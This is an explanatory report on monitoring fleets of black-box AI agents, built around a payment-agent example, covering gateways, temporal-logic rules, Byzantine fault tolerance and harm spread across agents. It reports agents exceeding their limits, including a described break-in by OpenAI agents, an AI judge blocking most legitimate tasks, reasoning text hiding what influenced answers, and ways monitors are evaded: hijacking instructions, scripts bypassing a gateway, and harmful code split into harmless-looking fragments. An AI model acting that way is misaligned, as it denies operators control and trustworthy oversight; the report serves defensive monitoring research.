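# Distributed runtime monitoring of AI agents whose internals are hidden

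## What makes a fleet of AI agents with hidden internals hard to monitor?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, messages or other programs instead of only answering in text. A fleet is many such agents running at once under one operator or in one shared environment. Runtime monitoring means checking the fleet's behavior against stated requirements while it runs. In distributed monitoring, several monitors share this job, and each has access to only part of the activity. Operators often can't see inside the models, so they treat each agent as a black box, a system they can judge only by its visible inputs and outputs.

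The need for monitoring has grown quickly. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, report that among the tools agents use, the share that act directly (editing files, running code, executing financial transactions) rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. They also claim that no mature monitoring infrastructure exists at this scale, though this is a judgement in an opinion piece. They point out that even a bank willing to pay for complete logs would find the data scattered across parties that do not share it.

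### The payment fleet

Suppose a company buys forty payment agents from outside vendors. Each agent reads invoices and sends money through the company's bank interface. The company requires that every payment be approved before it is sent, and that the agents' combined payments to any one supplier stay under a daily limit, say 10,000 euros.

To check either one, the company needs a record. An event is one recorded action or message, and a trace is a sequence of events in order. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, Ferrando (2026) gives each event an identifier, a source, a kind, a timestamp and some data. A typical event would be "agent 7 requested a payment of 300 euros to supplier S at 10:42". A monitor is a program, an AI model or a person that reads events and returns a verdict on them: satisfied, violated or not yet decidable. In runtime verification, a monitor checks a running system's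 trace against a formally stated requirement.

A monitor can check the approval requirement using only one agent's trace. It records each approval and checks that every payment has a matching earlier one. But as Ferrando points out, an agent's statement that a payment was approved is not evidence that it was, so the approval event has to come from a source the company trusts. The event also has to identify the payment it covers, or the monitor will accept an approval for one invoice as approval for another.

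The daily limit is a different kind of problem because a monitor that sees only one agent's trace cannot reliably check it. Suppose each of the forty agents sends one approved payment of 300 euros to the same supplier on the same day. The supplier receives 12,000 euros, which breaks the limit, but no single trace shows a violation. Ferrando's condition for a sufficient observation is that whenever two histories look identical to the monitor, the right answer must be the same for both. Agent 7's trace is the same whether the other thirty-nine agents paid nothing that day or 11,700 euros, but the right answers differ. A monitor confined to that trace must therefore get one of those days wrong. A more capable model would not help, because the missing information is in the other agents' traces.

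Rodríguez, Bonakdarpour and colleagues (2026), in *On the Solvability of Sound Distributed Verification under Byzantine Faults*, use the term "globally dependent" for safety properties that no partial view can certify. Their examples, such as leader election, come from classical distributed computing, but compliance with the daily limit is globally dependent too. A violation is easier to prove, because a monitor needs only genuine records of payments totalling more than 10,000 euros, even if other records are missing. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) calls such properties "monotone-witness", meaning that a finite set of events establishes the property and no further event can undo it. This would not hold if refunds were subtracted from the total. Certifying that the fleet stayed under the limit is much harder, because the company needs assurance that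 no other payments exist.

### Why the operator sees only outputs

The company usually cannot reduce these problems by looking inside the agents, and the first reason is commercial. The vendor or its supplier holds the model's weights. Many models write out reasoning before they answer, but customers may not receive it. Anthropic hides this text by default on Claude 5 and later models, though according to its documentation customers can opt in to a summary. On Amazon's cloud, buyers of Claude 4 models get a summary and an encrypted copy of the full text, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*.

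Agents that belong to another firm are even more opaque. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a widely supported protocol that lets one agent delegate work to another. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the protocol is designed for agents whose internals are hidden from each other. The delegating agent gets a card describing the other agent, a task identifier and the states the task passes through, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. If a company's payment agent delegates a currency conversion this way, the company's trace has a gap from the start of the conversion to its end.

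Even if the company did get the full reasoning text, it could not rely on it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families on tasks such as hard medical diagnosis. They compared how often a model reached the correct answer with and without a patient attribute in the prompt, which gives a lower bound on how often the attribute mattered. They then checked whether the reasoning mentioned that influence. To rule out after-the-fact rationalization, they looked at cases where the model reached the answer less than 1% of the time without writing its reasoning first. Even in these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct responses and a clinical attribute at least 24%, and the reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

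*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports another test, which used misleading hints. A monitor reading only the visible answer missed 55.4% of the cases in which a hint's influence was acknowledged in the reasoning text. In 11.8% of influenced cases, it was acknowledged in neither the reasoning nor the answer. Reasoning text can still be useful. Bürger and colleagues cite earlier work in which monitors caught cheating on coding tasks from the reasoning with high reliability, and they hypothesize that a scheme needing many consecutive steps of thought would show up in the text. For a payment fleet, it is probably sensible to treat any available reasoning text as a lead, but it cannot prove that an agent had no other reason for what it did.

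### Watching a payment and stopping it

A company can detect an agent's wrong tool calls before they execute by putting a gateway between the agent and the bank. The gateway holds an action back until a decision rule allows or blocks it, and it needs no access to the model because the requested payment is itself a visible output. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), which proposes reading a model's internal activations before it acts, says that a standard agent's wrong tool calls become visible only after execution, through logs or output checks. That is true when calls go straight from the agent to the bank, without a gateway.

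*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes how the gateway intercepts and suspends a tool call, then works out the state that the call would produce. If the policy forbids that state, the gateway blocks the call, discards the projected state and returns feedback to the agent. Otherwise the call runs and the new state becomes the current one. For the daily limit, the state is a running total per supplier. If a supplier has already been paid 9,800 euros that day, a request to pay another 300 would bring the total to 10,100, so the gateway blocks it.

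Observation and blocking should be treated separately, and the literature mostly does so. In *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues treat checking the correctness of observed behaviour as the core activity and list enforcement as a further one. A passive monitor that detects an unapproved payment can raise an alarm or start a recall, but it cannot block the payment.

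A gateway prevents violations only under certain conditions, and Ferrando proves that four are enough. Every payment must pass through the gateway. Decisions and payments must happen one at a time, so that each check uses the true total. The gateway must reject every request that would break the rule. Finally, a rejection or a gateway failure must stop the payment. The second condition looks especially easy to violate in a fleet. Suppose the total is 9,600 euros and two agents request 300 each at the same moment through two copies of the gateway. Both copies read 9,600, compute a new total of 9,900 and release the payment, which brings the supplier's total for the day to 10,200.

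Blocking also complicates the record. A blocked request moves no money but still belongs in the audit trail. A monitor that checks whether any agent has ever requested an unapproved payment will therefore correctly report "violated" forever after the first blocked attempt. If the company uses that verdict to control the gateway, the gateway will block every later payment, including approved ones.

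Both of the company's requirements are safety requirements, meaning that something bad must never happen. Any violation shows up in a finite trace, and nothing the fleet does later can undo it. A liveness requirement requires that something good eventually happens, such as every approved invoice being paid. No finite trace can show that this requirement has been violated, because the payment could still come later. Adding a thirty-day deadline turns it into a safety requirement, which a monitor can check. A gateway that blocked everything would satisfy both of the company's requirements, but no invoices would be paid.

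The same tension arises whenever a monitor fails to answer in time. The gateway can block the payment (fail-closed), which protects safety but causes a delay, or let it through (fail-open), which avoids the delay but gives up that protection. Protocols for replicated services involve the same trade-off. The protocol in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) keeps its answers consistent however slow the network is, but guarantees that clients eventually get a reply only if delays do not grow indefinitely.

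### Monitors that stop and monitors that lie

So far, this section has assumed that the monitors work, but they can also fail. In a crash fault, a component stops and sends no further messages. In a Byzantine fault, it may do anything, including send false messages, send nothing or send different messages to different parties. The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease in which traitorous generals around a besieged city send conflicting messages to their colleagues. A crash is a special case of a Byzantine fault and is hard to detect, because without a bound on message delays nobody can tell a crashed monitor from a slow one.

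A monitor can be Byzantine without being malicious, such as when it misreads yen as euros or when hidden instructions in an invoice hijack an AI monitor. The agents can be Byzantine too, and they can act together, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

Let n be the number of monitors and t the largest number of them that the company assumes to be faulty. Three counts cover most versions of the question of how many monitors the company needs.

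- Any t+1 reports include at least one honest one. At most t can come from faulty monitors, so at least one does not.
- Any 2t+1 reports have an honest majority. Remove the t that may be false and t+1 are left, which is more than t.
- Agreement needs more than 3t members, so at least 3t+1, when senders can tell different parties different things and messages carry no transferable signatures. With three members and one liar, an honest member who hears conflicting accounts cannot tell who lied.

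With t = 1, the numbers are 2, 3 and 4. "Honest" here means only that a monitor follows the protocol, so an honest monitor can still be wrong about a payment it was never shown. Schneider's 1990 tutorial, *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, gives the first two counts as the number of copies a service needs. If faulty copies can only stop, and others can detect this, t+1 copies suffice because any output that arrives is correct. If faulty copies can send false outputs, the service needs 2t+1 copies and a majority vote.

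The third count comes from a case with three monitors, A, B and C, in which A reports on a payment to the other two. B hears "approved" from A, but C tells B that A said "not approved". B can't tell whether C is lying or A told them different things, because B receives the same messages either way. Since A may be honest, B has to record "approved". If A did tell C "not approved", C must record that for the same reason. So when A is the liar, two honest monitors end up with opposite records. Lamport and colleagues extend this to larger groups by contradiction. If 3t members could tolerate t liars, three members could each simulate a third of them and tolerate one liar, which the three-monitor case shows is impossible.

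If A's signature is transferable, meaning that a third party can check it, C can show B the signed "not approved", and the two contradictory statements prove that A is faulty. *Byzantine Generals in the Permissionless Setting* (2021) restates the classical result that, with signatures and reliable message delivery, some protocols for broadcasting a value tolerate any number of faulty members. Castro and Liskov sign their messages but still need 3t+1 members to tolerate t faulty ones, because they assume no fixed bound on delays. Their service must be able to proceed after n−t replies, since t members may never answer. But those t may only be slow, in which case t of the replies that did arrive could be false. The remaining n−2t honest replies must outnumber the t false ones, so n must exceed 3t.

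### What the older disciplines take for granted

Methods for monitoring a fleet draw on three older fields, and each bought its guarantees with assumptions about the watched system and the watchers.

Runtime verification is appealing here largely because it needs a written specification and a trace but can treat the system itself as a black box. But it has usually assumed that every participant can be trusted. Sánchez, Schneider and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains*, note that most work on distributed systems assumes that nodes do not crash and that the network does not lose, corrupt or reorder messages. Francalanza, Pérez and Sánchez, in *Runtime Verification for Decentralised and Distributed Systems*, adopt the convention that the monitored system does not fail. Some recent work relaxes these assumptions. *Sound Distributed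 Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* allows events to go missing or arrive late, but in its core model no node forges them. Rodríguez and colleagues allow monitors to behave dishonestly but assume that they cannot tamper with the system they monitor. A payment agent that writes its own log does not fit either model well.

Fault detection assumes that the watched system may misbehave. *PeerReview* (2007) keeps a secure record of the messages each node sends and receives, and exposes nodes whose behaviour deviates from a reference implementation. The method requires that correct nodes act deterministically, nodes can sign messages, and each node is periodically checked by a correct one.

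Byzantine fault tolerance, as Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel describe it, masks a bounded number of faults and need not identify the faulty component. Several copies of a service process the same requests, and at most t of them may be faulty. In Castro and Liskov's protocol, the client accepts a result once t+1 copies have returned it. The copies must be deterministic, start in the same state and fail independently. To keep failures independent when someone is attacking the system, Castro and Liskov say each copy should run different code on a different operating system, with a different root password and a different administrator.

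The first difficulty is that AI agents may not be deterministic. In *Beyond Component Testing*, a survey of 262 papers on validating agents, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) observe that random sampling in the model, contingent planning and changing tool availability can lead an agent down different paths from the same starting state. A payment agent replayed on yesterday's invoices may query the bank in a different order or word its messages differently, so a strict comparison like the one in *PeerReview* would flag an honest agent. The company can limit this problem by comparing only the payee and the amount, and by writing the gateway and the ledger as ordinary deterministic programs.

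The assumption that failures are independent is harder to defend. Forty agents built on one model are effectively one implementation running forty times, so an invoice that misleads one of them may well mislead the rest. AI monitors that share a model or training data have the same problem. If their failures are correlated, meaning they are wrong together more often than independence would predict, it is unrealistic to assume a small t, and all three counts depend on t.

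Agents are also hard to monitor because it is hard to specify what they should do. The two payment rules make a good example because they are easy to write down. Mirto and colleagues list goals that are more typical of agents, such as "act helpfully" or "escalate appropriately", and describe them as partial and dependent on context. Schneider defines a fault as behaviour that is no longer consistent with the specification. So if an agent pays an invoice that any careful clerk would have queried, but an approval is on file and the day's total is under the limit, the payment is not a fault under the company's two rules.

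## What can one monitor establish from an agent's outputs?

Once a company has stated a rule precisely, turning it into a monitor is largely mechanical. Such rules are usually written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about how programs behave over time. LTL adds four operators to "and", "or" and "not". G p means p holds at every step from now on. F p means p holds now or at some later step. X p means p holds at the next step. p U q means q eventually holds, and p holds at every step before then.

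For a single invoice, "no payment before approval" becomes:

(¬pay U approve) ∨ G ¬pay

Either no payment happens until the approval arrives, or no payment ever happens. The second half covers an invoice that nobody approves or pays. That invoice breaks no rule, but it fails the first half because U (until) requires the approval to arrive eventually. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses the same formula for a shop that allows refunds only after a policy check.

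### From a formula to a verdict

A standard construction turns the formula into an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that reads one event at a time. This one has three states and starts in "waiting". An approval moves it to "approved", a payment moves it to "violated", and any other event leaves it where it is. Once it reaches "approved" or "violated", it stays there. Three short traces for invoice 17 give these results:

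| Trace | State after each event | Three-valued verdict | Four-valued verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| read, approve, pay | waiting, approved, approved | satisfied | permanently satisfied |
| read, pay, approve | waiting, violated, violated | violated | permanently violated |
| read, check balance | waiting, waiting | not yet decidable | satisfied so far |

"Satisfied" means that every possible continuation of the trace satisfies the formula, and "violated" means that every continuation violates it. This is why the late approval in the second trace doesn't change the verdict. The four-valued scheme splits the undecided cases by whether the formula would hold if the trace ended now.

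The automaton handles one invoice, so the company needs a copy for each. Even then, an agent could pay invoice 17 twice, because the formula doesn't restrict what happens after the approval. The company would have to notice this and add another rule, such as one that allows at most one payment per invoice.

Checking the daily limit requires arithmetic, which plain LTL lacks. Xiao and colleagues keep counters outside the automaton and pass it only the result of a comparison, such as whether the supplier's total is at most 10,000 euros. The automaton therefore stays finite, and the work per event does not grow with the length of the trace.

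### Requirements that no finite trace can settle

Suppose the company also requires a receipt to follow every payment, written G(pay → F receipt). After a payment, the verdict is "violated so far". A receipt changes it to "satisfied so far", and the next payment changes it back. The verdict never becomes final, because a missing receipt may still arrive and a later payment may still go without one.

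A requirement is monitorable if, after every finite trace, some continuation would settle it. The approval rule is monitorable because either an approval or a payment settles it, but the receipt rule is not. A liveness requirement such as "invoice 17 eventually gets paid" is monitorable only because a payment would confirm it.

Besides setting a deadline, the company can declare an end to the trace. Xiao and colleagues count any obligation still pending when an agent's session ends as a failure. They also support a stricter version in which the monitor rejects the agent's next action unless it is the required one. Payment agents that run around the clock have no natural session end, so the company would have to choose one, such as the close of each business day.

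### What the monitor needs to receive

A correct automaton still gives wrong answers if its input lacks information the rule depends on. AgenticRV, Ferrando's proposed monitoring architecture, collects events from several agent frameworks and gives each monitor its own filtered view. The filtering protects confidential data but can remove evidence a monitor needs to check its rule.

Ferrando's condition for a sufficient observation can be written formally. Let obs(τ) be what the monitor receives when the full trace is τ, let b(τ) be the right answer, and let H be the set of traces that can occur. The observation is sufficient if, for all τ and τ′ in H:

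obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′)

Some monitor can answer correctly on every trace in H exactly when this condition holds. A monitor that uses only obs(τ) gives the same answer on any two traces with the same observation, so if it is always correct, those traces must have the same correct answer. Conversely, if the condition holds, a monitor can respond to each observation w with the correct answer for any trace that produces w, because all such traces have the same correct answer.

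Suppose a rule requires payments to go to the payee named in the approval, but an engineer deletes the payee field from every event for privacy. One day, a manager approves 300 euros for supplier S and an agent pays S. Another day, after the same approval, the agent pays a fraudster. The monitor receives "invoice 17 approved, 300 euros; invoice 17 paid, 300 euros" both times, so it must be wrong on one of the days. The gateway could reject every such request, but it would also block the honest payments.

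However, the monitor does not need the supplier's name. A trusted program could replace each payee's name with a consistent code before the events reach the monitor. The monitor could then compare the code on the approval with the code on the payment, and keep a daily total for each code.

Ferrando tested a similar loss of information with an agent that needed approval for an incident before sending a report about it. With the full view, the system blocked all six unsafe reporting requests and allowed both safe ones. Without the incident identifier, it let one unsafe report through because approval for one incident looked like approval for another. When the temporal monitor received the reporting calls but not the approvals, the system blocked both safe reports.

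Filtering can also distort how a monitor measures time. One of Ferrando's rules requires an approval within the last six observed steps, so removing "irrelevant" events makes an old approval look recent. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a related mistake. A single tool call can make several facts true at once, and a monitor that reads them as successive steps will get its time windows wrong. If the company trusts the timestamps, it can instead write the rule in clock time, such as "approved within the last 24 hours".

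### When blocking prevents a violation

Ferrando gives four conditions for prevention: every payment goes through the gateway, requests are checked and paid one at a time, the gateway's rejections are correct, and a block holds even if the gateway fails. A proof by induction shows that these suffice. The record of completed payments starts out breaking no safety rule. A blocked request leaves the record unchanged, and the gateway releases a request only if the resulting record still complies. So the record complies after every step as long as the four conditions hold, though each is easy to break in practice.

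An agent can bypass the gateway without making a suspicious tool call. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which an agent ran a script that created an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original file. The policy required an integrity check between those two steps, but both happened inside the script, and the monitor received only the call that started it. A payment agent that can run code and reach the bank directly could send money the same way. The company can prevent this by ensuring that only the gateway has the bank credentials.

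If two copies of the gateway work from the same total, they break the condition that payments be checked one at a time. Both checks finish before either payment appears in the log, so ordering the log correctly would not help. The gateway has to check the limit and reserve the amount in a single indivisible operation.

The gateway can also apply the wrong rule or receive wrong data. If it checks a payment's amount against the limit but ignores the currency, it will allow 10,000 pounds as if they were euros. In one of Ferrando's tests, the temporal monitor received a label that wrongly marked a report as clean when it contained a secret. Used alone, that monitor let the report through, but a second monitor that checked the report's text caught the secret.

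Finally, a correct rejection can come too late. If the bank connector waits two seconds for the gateway and then sends the payment anyway, a gateway too overloaded to respond in time can't stop the payment.

A gateway must also recover after it blocks a request. In Ferrando's solution, the gateway checks only whether the current request is permissible given the relevant history, while a separate audit monitor records the blocked attempt. Resetting the gateway's monitor after each rejection would be a mistake because it could erase valid approvals.

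Ferrando tested the combined system on 34 tool decisions, six of them unsafe. With no monitor, all six unsafe actions ran. The temporal monitor and the text monitor each let two through when used alone, but together they blocked all six without blocking a safe one. A script chose the actions, so the experiment tests the enforcement mechanism but doesn't estimate how often real agents would evade it.

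### Rules applied to language-model agents

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, tested formal rules on agents that choose their own actions. Their system, Agent-C, checks each tool call before it runs. One rule lets an agent open an order only if it has already looked up the customer successfully and the order belongs to that customer. Agent-C translates the rules and the trace into logical constraints, and a solver determines whether the trace could still comply with the proposed call added. If not, Agent-C makes the model try again. With open-weight models it can back up within a half-written call, but with models behind a commercial interface it has to prompt again, which uses more tokens.

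Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 93% of the retail tasks and 70% of the airline tasks without Agent-C, and in 100% of both with it. On 17 adversarial retail tasks, the agent completed the harmful goal in 29% without Agent-C and in none with it. The rules did not make the agent less useful, since the share of ordinary retail tasks it completed within policy rose from 76.5% to 80.5%.

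The researchers encoded the policies themselves and then measured compliance with those same policies, so the perfect score mostly confirms that Agent-C enforced the rules it had. Rules written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave identical results, but they were tested on only one benchmark and one small model. An AI model played the customers throughout, and the method assumes that no other process changes the tools' data. A more serious weakness for a payment company is that Agent-C records a customer's consent through an extra tool available to the agent. If the agent can call that tool without real consent, the recorded approval is only the agent's own claim.

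Xiao and colleagues had an AI model draft the rules for their supervisor, ContrAgent, and had people review them before use. They tested it on customer-service procedures in seven domains, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. With ContrAgent, the share of forbidden tasks that the system stopped rose from 32% to 98%, while success on permitted tasks fell from 91% to 90%. A second AI model that judged each call also stopped 98% of forbidden tasks, but it blocked so much legitimate work that success on permitted tasks fell to 24%.

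When Xiao and colleagues ran the same rules over recorded runs from 23 models, the rules caught about 75% of 5,435 unsafe runs, so the 98% is not a general detection rate. Rates for individual models ranged from 54.7% to 100%. Correcting the most influential input raised the overall rate by only 0.3 percentage points. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the remaining misses came mainly from gaps in the rules.

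In VIGIL, a system by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 drafts formal rules from the documents that come with agent "skills", which are reusable packages of instructions, scripts and tools. A solver then decides whether a run breaks these rules and, if it does, identifies the call responsible. A rule can require that two events concern the same object, so checking one file does not count as checking another.

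On 152 recorded runs, VIGIL caught 69 of 72 violations and raised false alarms on 8 of 80 harmless runs. Claude Opus 4.6, judging the full runs directly, caught 48 and raised 5 false alarms. VIGIL's misses came from steps hidden inside scripts, and its false alarms came from badly drafted rules. In one case, the rule omitted the word "bulk" from a restriction on bulk calendar changes, so VIGIL flagged the rescheduling of a single event.

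Li and colleagues excluded runs in which the specification was ambiguous or the trace lacked the evidence to judge whether the run violated it. That makes the labels more reliable, but the detection rate probably overstates how well VIGIL would do on unselected runs. They also applied VIGIL to 216 runs that used skills published by companies and open-source projects, and confirmed 34 of its 44 alerts as violations. For safety, they replaced external commands with stand-ins that only logged the calls, so this part of the study did not test live blocking.

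*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) estimates probabilities instead of checking whether a run has broken a rule. It monitors an agent's inputs and outputs and learns a Markov decision process, a model of the agent's states, its possible actions and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A probabilistic model checker then uses this model to calculate quantities such as the chance that the agent will finish its task. Developers define the states and choose which quantities to calculate by hand. Koohestani demonstrated the idea on a bug-fixing agent but reported no miss or false-alarm rates.

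For the payment fleet, such a forecast could show that an agent is likely to get stuck, but it cannot replace the gateway. If the company has recorded 1,000 payments without a duplicate, the true rate of duplicates could still be 0.3%, since at that rate a sample of this size would contain none about 5% of the time. This calculation assumes that the payments are independent and that the agent keeps behaving as before. A vendor update or a malicious invoice could make both assumptions false.

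### Looking for harms that no rule names

A company can also look for unusual behaviour without specifying in advance what would be wrong. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) tested this on programs that AI agents wrote and then left to run alone. A statistical monitor learned the usual ranges of recorded variables from 20 normal runs of each program. It raised an alarm when a later run went outside those ranges or, where it could count successes, when it counted too few. The researchers then changed the environment and counted a failure if a program kept less than half of its original performance. They counted the failure as missed if the monitor raised an alarm in fewer than half of the test runs.

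The statistical monitor missed 5% of failures in a submarine game, 18% in a platform game and none in a task that managed computing capacity. When the environment had not changed, it raised false alarms on at most 3% of runs in all three. But when the environment changed and the program still worked, it raised an alarm in 52% to 69% of cases. It did badly in two other domains. In AppWorld, where programs compile reports from several applications, it missed 61% of failures because the changes affected formats and identities that it did not record. In the survival game Craftax, it raised an alarm on 68% of normal days.

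A simpler monitor worked about as well where success was visible. It raised an alarm when a run's successes fell below half the normal average. In the same three domains, it missed 7% to 9% of failures and raised an alarm in at most 11% of cases where a changed environment did no serious harm. A payment company could similarly track how many approved invoices its agents pay each day. This count would not catch fraud, because a fraudulent payment looks like a success until someone complains.

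The study also shows how a specific rule can miss a total failure. One program for the submarine game checked that reaching a diver increased the number of divers on board. When the researchers made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached one, so the check never applied and rescues fell to zero without an alarm. The payment rules have the same gap, since a fleet that stops paying satisfies both.

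Cao and colleagues studied accidental failures in programs, so their miss rates do not apply to agents that try to avoid detection. An attacker who knows the usual payment sizes could stay within them. For the payment fleet, a statistical alarm works best as a reason to investigate, especially since a harmless change in the company's suppliers could trigger it.

### Are narrow rules worth having?

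A common objection to formal monitoring is that the most important harms are hard to state as rules, and the evidence partly supports this. Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on recorded attacks in which hidden instructions tried to hijack an agent. In 82% of the attacks it missed, the agent made no malicious tool call. Some of these attacks only distracted the agent, and others put the harm in its written answer. In the remaining 18%, the agent made a harmful call using legitimate values. A similar case would be a payment to a real supplier for work it never did.

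Rules that are easy to formalize may also matter little. In another test, Xiao and colleagues found that 97% to 99% of Claude 3.7's successful runs broke a policy against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. The number of such violations is a poor measure of how much harm an agent does.

Rules can cover location, timing and the meaning of text as well as the order of events. Kekatos and colleagues give the example of a medical evacuation flight whose cargo field looks normal while the free text mentions ammunition. In simulations, their system stopped every attack with no observed false positives when it combined all three kinds of rule, but a substantial share of attacks succeeded when it used only one or two. A monitor that interprets text can misread it, so the checks on meaning are less certain than a formal check.

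The best reply to the objection is that a narrow rule can limit the damage without identifying the motive or the trick behind it. This reply works well for payments, because stealing the company's money through its agents requires a payment. If Ferrando's four conditions hold, even a fully hijacked fleet cannot pay an unapproved invoice or send one supplier more than 10,000 euros in a day. The reply is much weaker for an agent that gives customers advice, because the text itself may be harmful.

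The limit also has to match the loss the company cares about. With 200 suppliers, the per-supplier rule still lets the agents pay out 2 million euros a day if the approvals are in place. A company that could not absorb that loss would also need a limit on the fleet's total payments.

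## What do monitors miss when harm is spread over many agents?

The gateway can enforce the daily limit because the company knows to add up all payments to one supplier in a day. Suppose a fraudster registers twenty shell companies as suppliers, and a careless manager approves invoices from all of them. If the fleet pays each one 9,000 euros, the fraudster collects 180,000 euros in a day. Every payment has an approval, and every supplier's total is under the limit. The harm shows only in the total across all twenty suppliers, which no monitor computes because the company doesn't know they are connected.

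This kind of harm can happen without anyone intending it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that share a daily pool of credits for an outside service. Each agent uses the service whenever that helps with its own task. The pool runs out early and every agent stalls, including those that used very little. The paper lists remedies including quotas, pricing and circuit breakers, which slow or pause all the agents when total use crosses a threshold. These work, as a running total does for the daily limit, because someone has already decided which quantity matters. Monitoring is much harder when the monitor has to work out from behaviour alone which agents or payments belong together.

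### How much can a partial view reveal?

A monitor that sees one agent may still have a little evidence, since a hijacked agent's payments could look slightly different from an honest one's. Total variation distance (TV) measures how different. For two probability distributions P and Q over the things a monitor might observe, it is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(o) − Q(o)|

where the sum runs over every possible observation o. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Say an honest agent's payments are 50% small, 30% medium and 20% large, and a hijacked agent's are 45%, 30% and 25%. The differences are 5, 0 and 5 percentage points, so TV is 0.05.

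Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, use TV to limit what any detector can do. If harmful and harmless pieces differ by at most ε in the monitor's view, then every detector that uses only that view satisfies

true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV ≤ ε

The best possible detector flags only the observations that are more probable under harm. Its advantage, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, is then the sum of the positive differences between the two distributions, which equals TV. In the payment example, the best rule flags every large payment. It catches 25% of the hijacked agent's payments and wrongly flags 20% of the honest agent's, and a more intelligent monitor could not widen this 5-point gap.

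*SwarmReconGuard* (Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya, 2026) states the limit in terms of accuracy. When harmful and harmless cases are equally common, the best possible accuracy is ½(1 + TV). This follows from the bound above, because accuracy is then the average of the true-positive rate and one minus the false-positive rate. A TV of 0.1 gives a best possible accuracy of 55%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

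Hu and Wang's bound applies to a monitor that sees one piece at a time, so a monitor that sees more can do better than the bound allows. Tavakkoli and colleagues' bound applies to everything the defender observes. If the complete record would look the same with or without an attack, the total variation distance (TV) is 0 and no monitor of that record can do better than guessing.

Running the same weak check on every agent and raising an alarm if any check flags a problem doesn't help much. Suppose there are forty agents, and each check has a 1% false-alarm rate and detects misbehavior at most 2% of the time (ε = 0.01). If the checks are independent, there will be at least one alarm on 33% of harmless days and on at most 55% of days when all forty agents misbehave. Hu and Wang point out that most of the extra detection comes from accepting more false alarms.

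### Adding weak signals together

A monitor does better when it adds up the evidence before deciding. In a larger fleet, for example, a monitor might give each agent a daily suspicion score. Honest agents' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone has hijacked fifty agents, which shifts each one's mean to 0.5. For a single agent, the total variation distance (TV) between the honest and hijacked distributions is about 0.2, so the best possible accuracy in telling them apart is 60%.

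If the monitor sums the scores of those fifty agents, the shifts add up to 25, while the standard deviation grows only to √50, or about 7.1. The sum is then 25/7.1 ≈ 3.5 standard deviations above normal, and the best possible accuracy rises to 96%.

If the same fifty agents are hidden among 10,000 and a monitor sums all the scores, the shift is still 25, but the standard deviation is now √10,000 = 100, so z is only 0.25. TV falls to about 0.1, and the monitor is back to 55% accuracy. A monitor that first clusters agents by something they share, such as a supplier or an invoice template, has a chance of testing the right fifty together. The clustering need not be perfect, but it has to be fairly good, because a cluster of 500 that contains all fifty gives a z of only 1.1.

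The monitor can't form its groups by picking the agents with the highest scores, because the top fifty of 10,000 honest agents would average about 2.9, far above the hijacked agents' 0.5. The calculation also holds only if honest agents' scores are independent, and they may all shift together at the end of the month or after a vendor update. A correlation of 0.05 between every pair cuts the z-score for the fifty hijacked agents from 3.5 to 1.9.

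### What does a wider view recover?

Hu and Wang tested detectors on harm that appears only when agents' outputs are combined. Three agents each produced a fragment that looked like part of an ordinary report, and a final agent assembled the fragments into a program that leaked credentials. The researchers varied how much of the program was visible in any one fragment. They scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

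In a second test, on a public benchmark, an existing detector scored 0.82 to 0.84 when the attack was only split into fragments. The score fell to about 0.5 when each fragment also looked harmless by itself, and joining the fragments into one longer text did not help. Checking whether the fragments could fit together into a single object separated the two classes perfectly.

Assembled code was easier to recognise. A monitor trained only on harmless traffic reached a mean AUROC of 0.874 on it, but caught only 25% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. A gate that decoded the program before it ran blocked all 50 attacks on each of four models, but the researchers had given it the encoding family in advance. Without that information, a monitor with access to every fragment blocked none of 50 attacks, and a language model that tried to reconstruct the program blocked 6.

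The code monitor also failed outside its narrow setting. When the harmless traffic included real programming work, its AUROC fell to 0.09, because ordinary code looked more like code than the disguised attack did. When the fragments formed a harmful instruction in plain language instead of a program, a strict version of the monitor scored 0.406, again worse than chance. So a monitor can have all the data and still miss the harm if the data is in the wrong form. The payment company could collect all forty agents' logs in one database and still miss a breach of the daily limit if the name is spelled "Müller GmbH" on half the invoices and "Mueller GmbH" on the other half.

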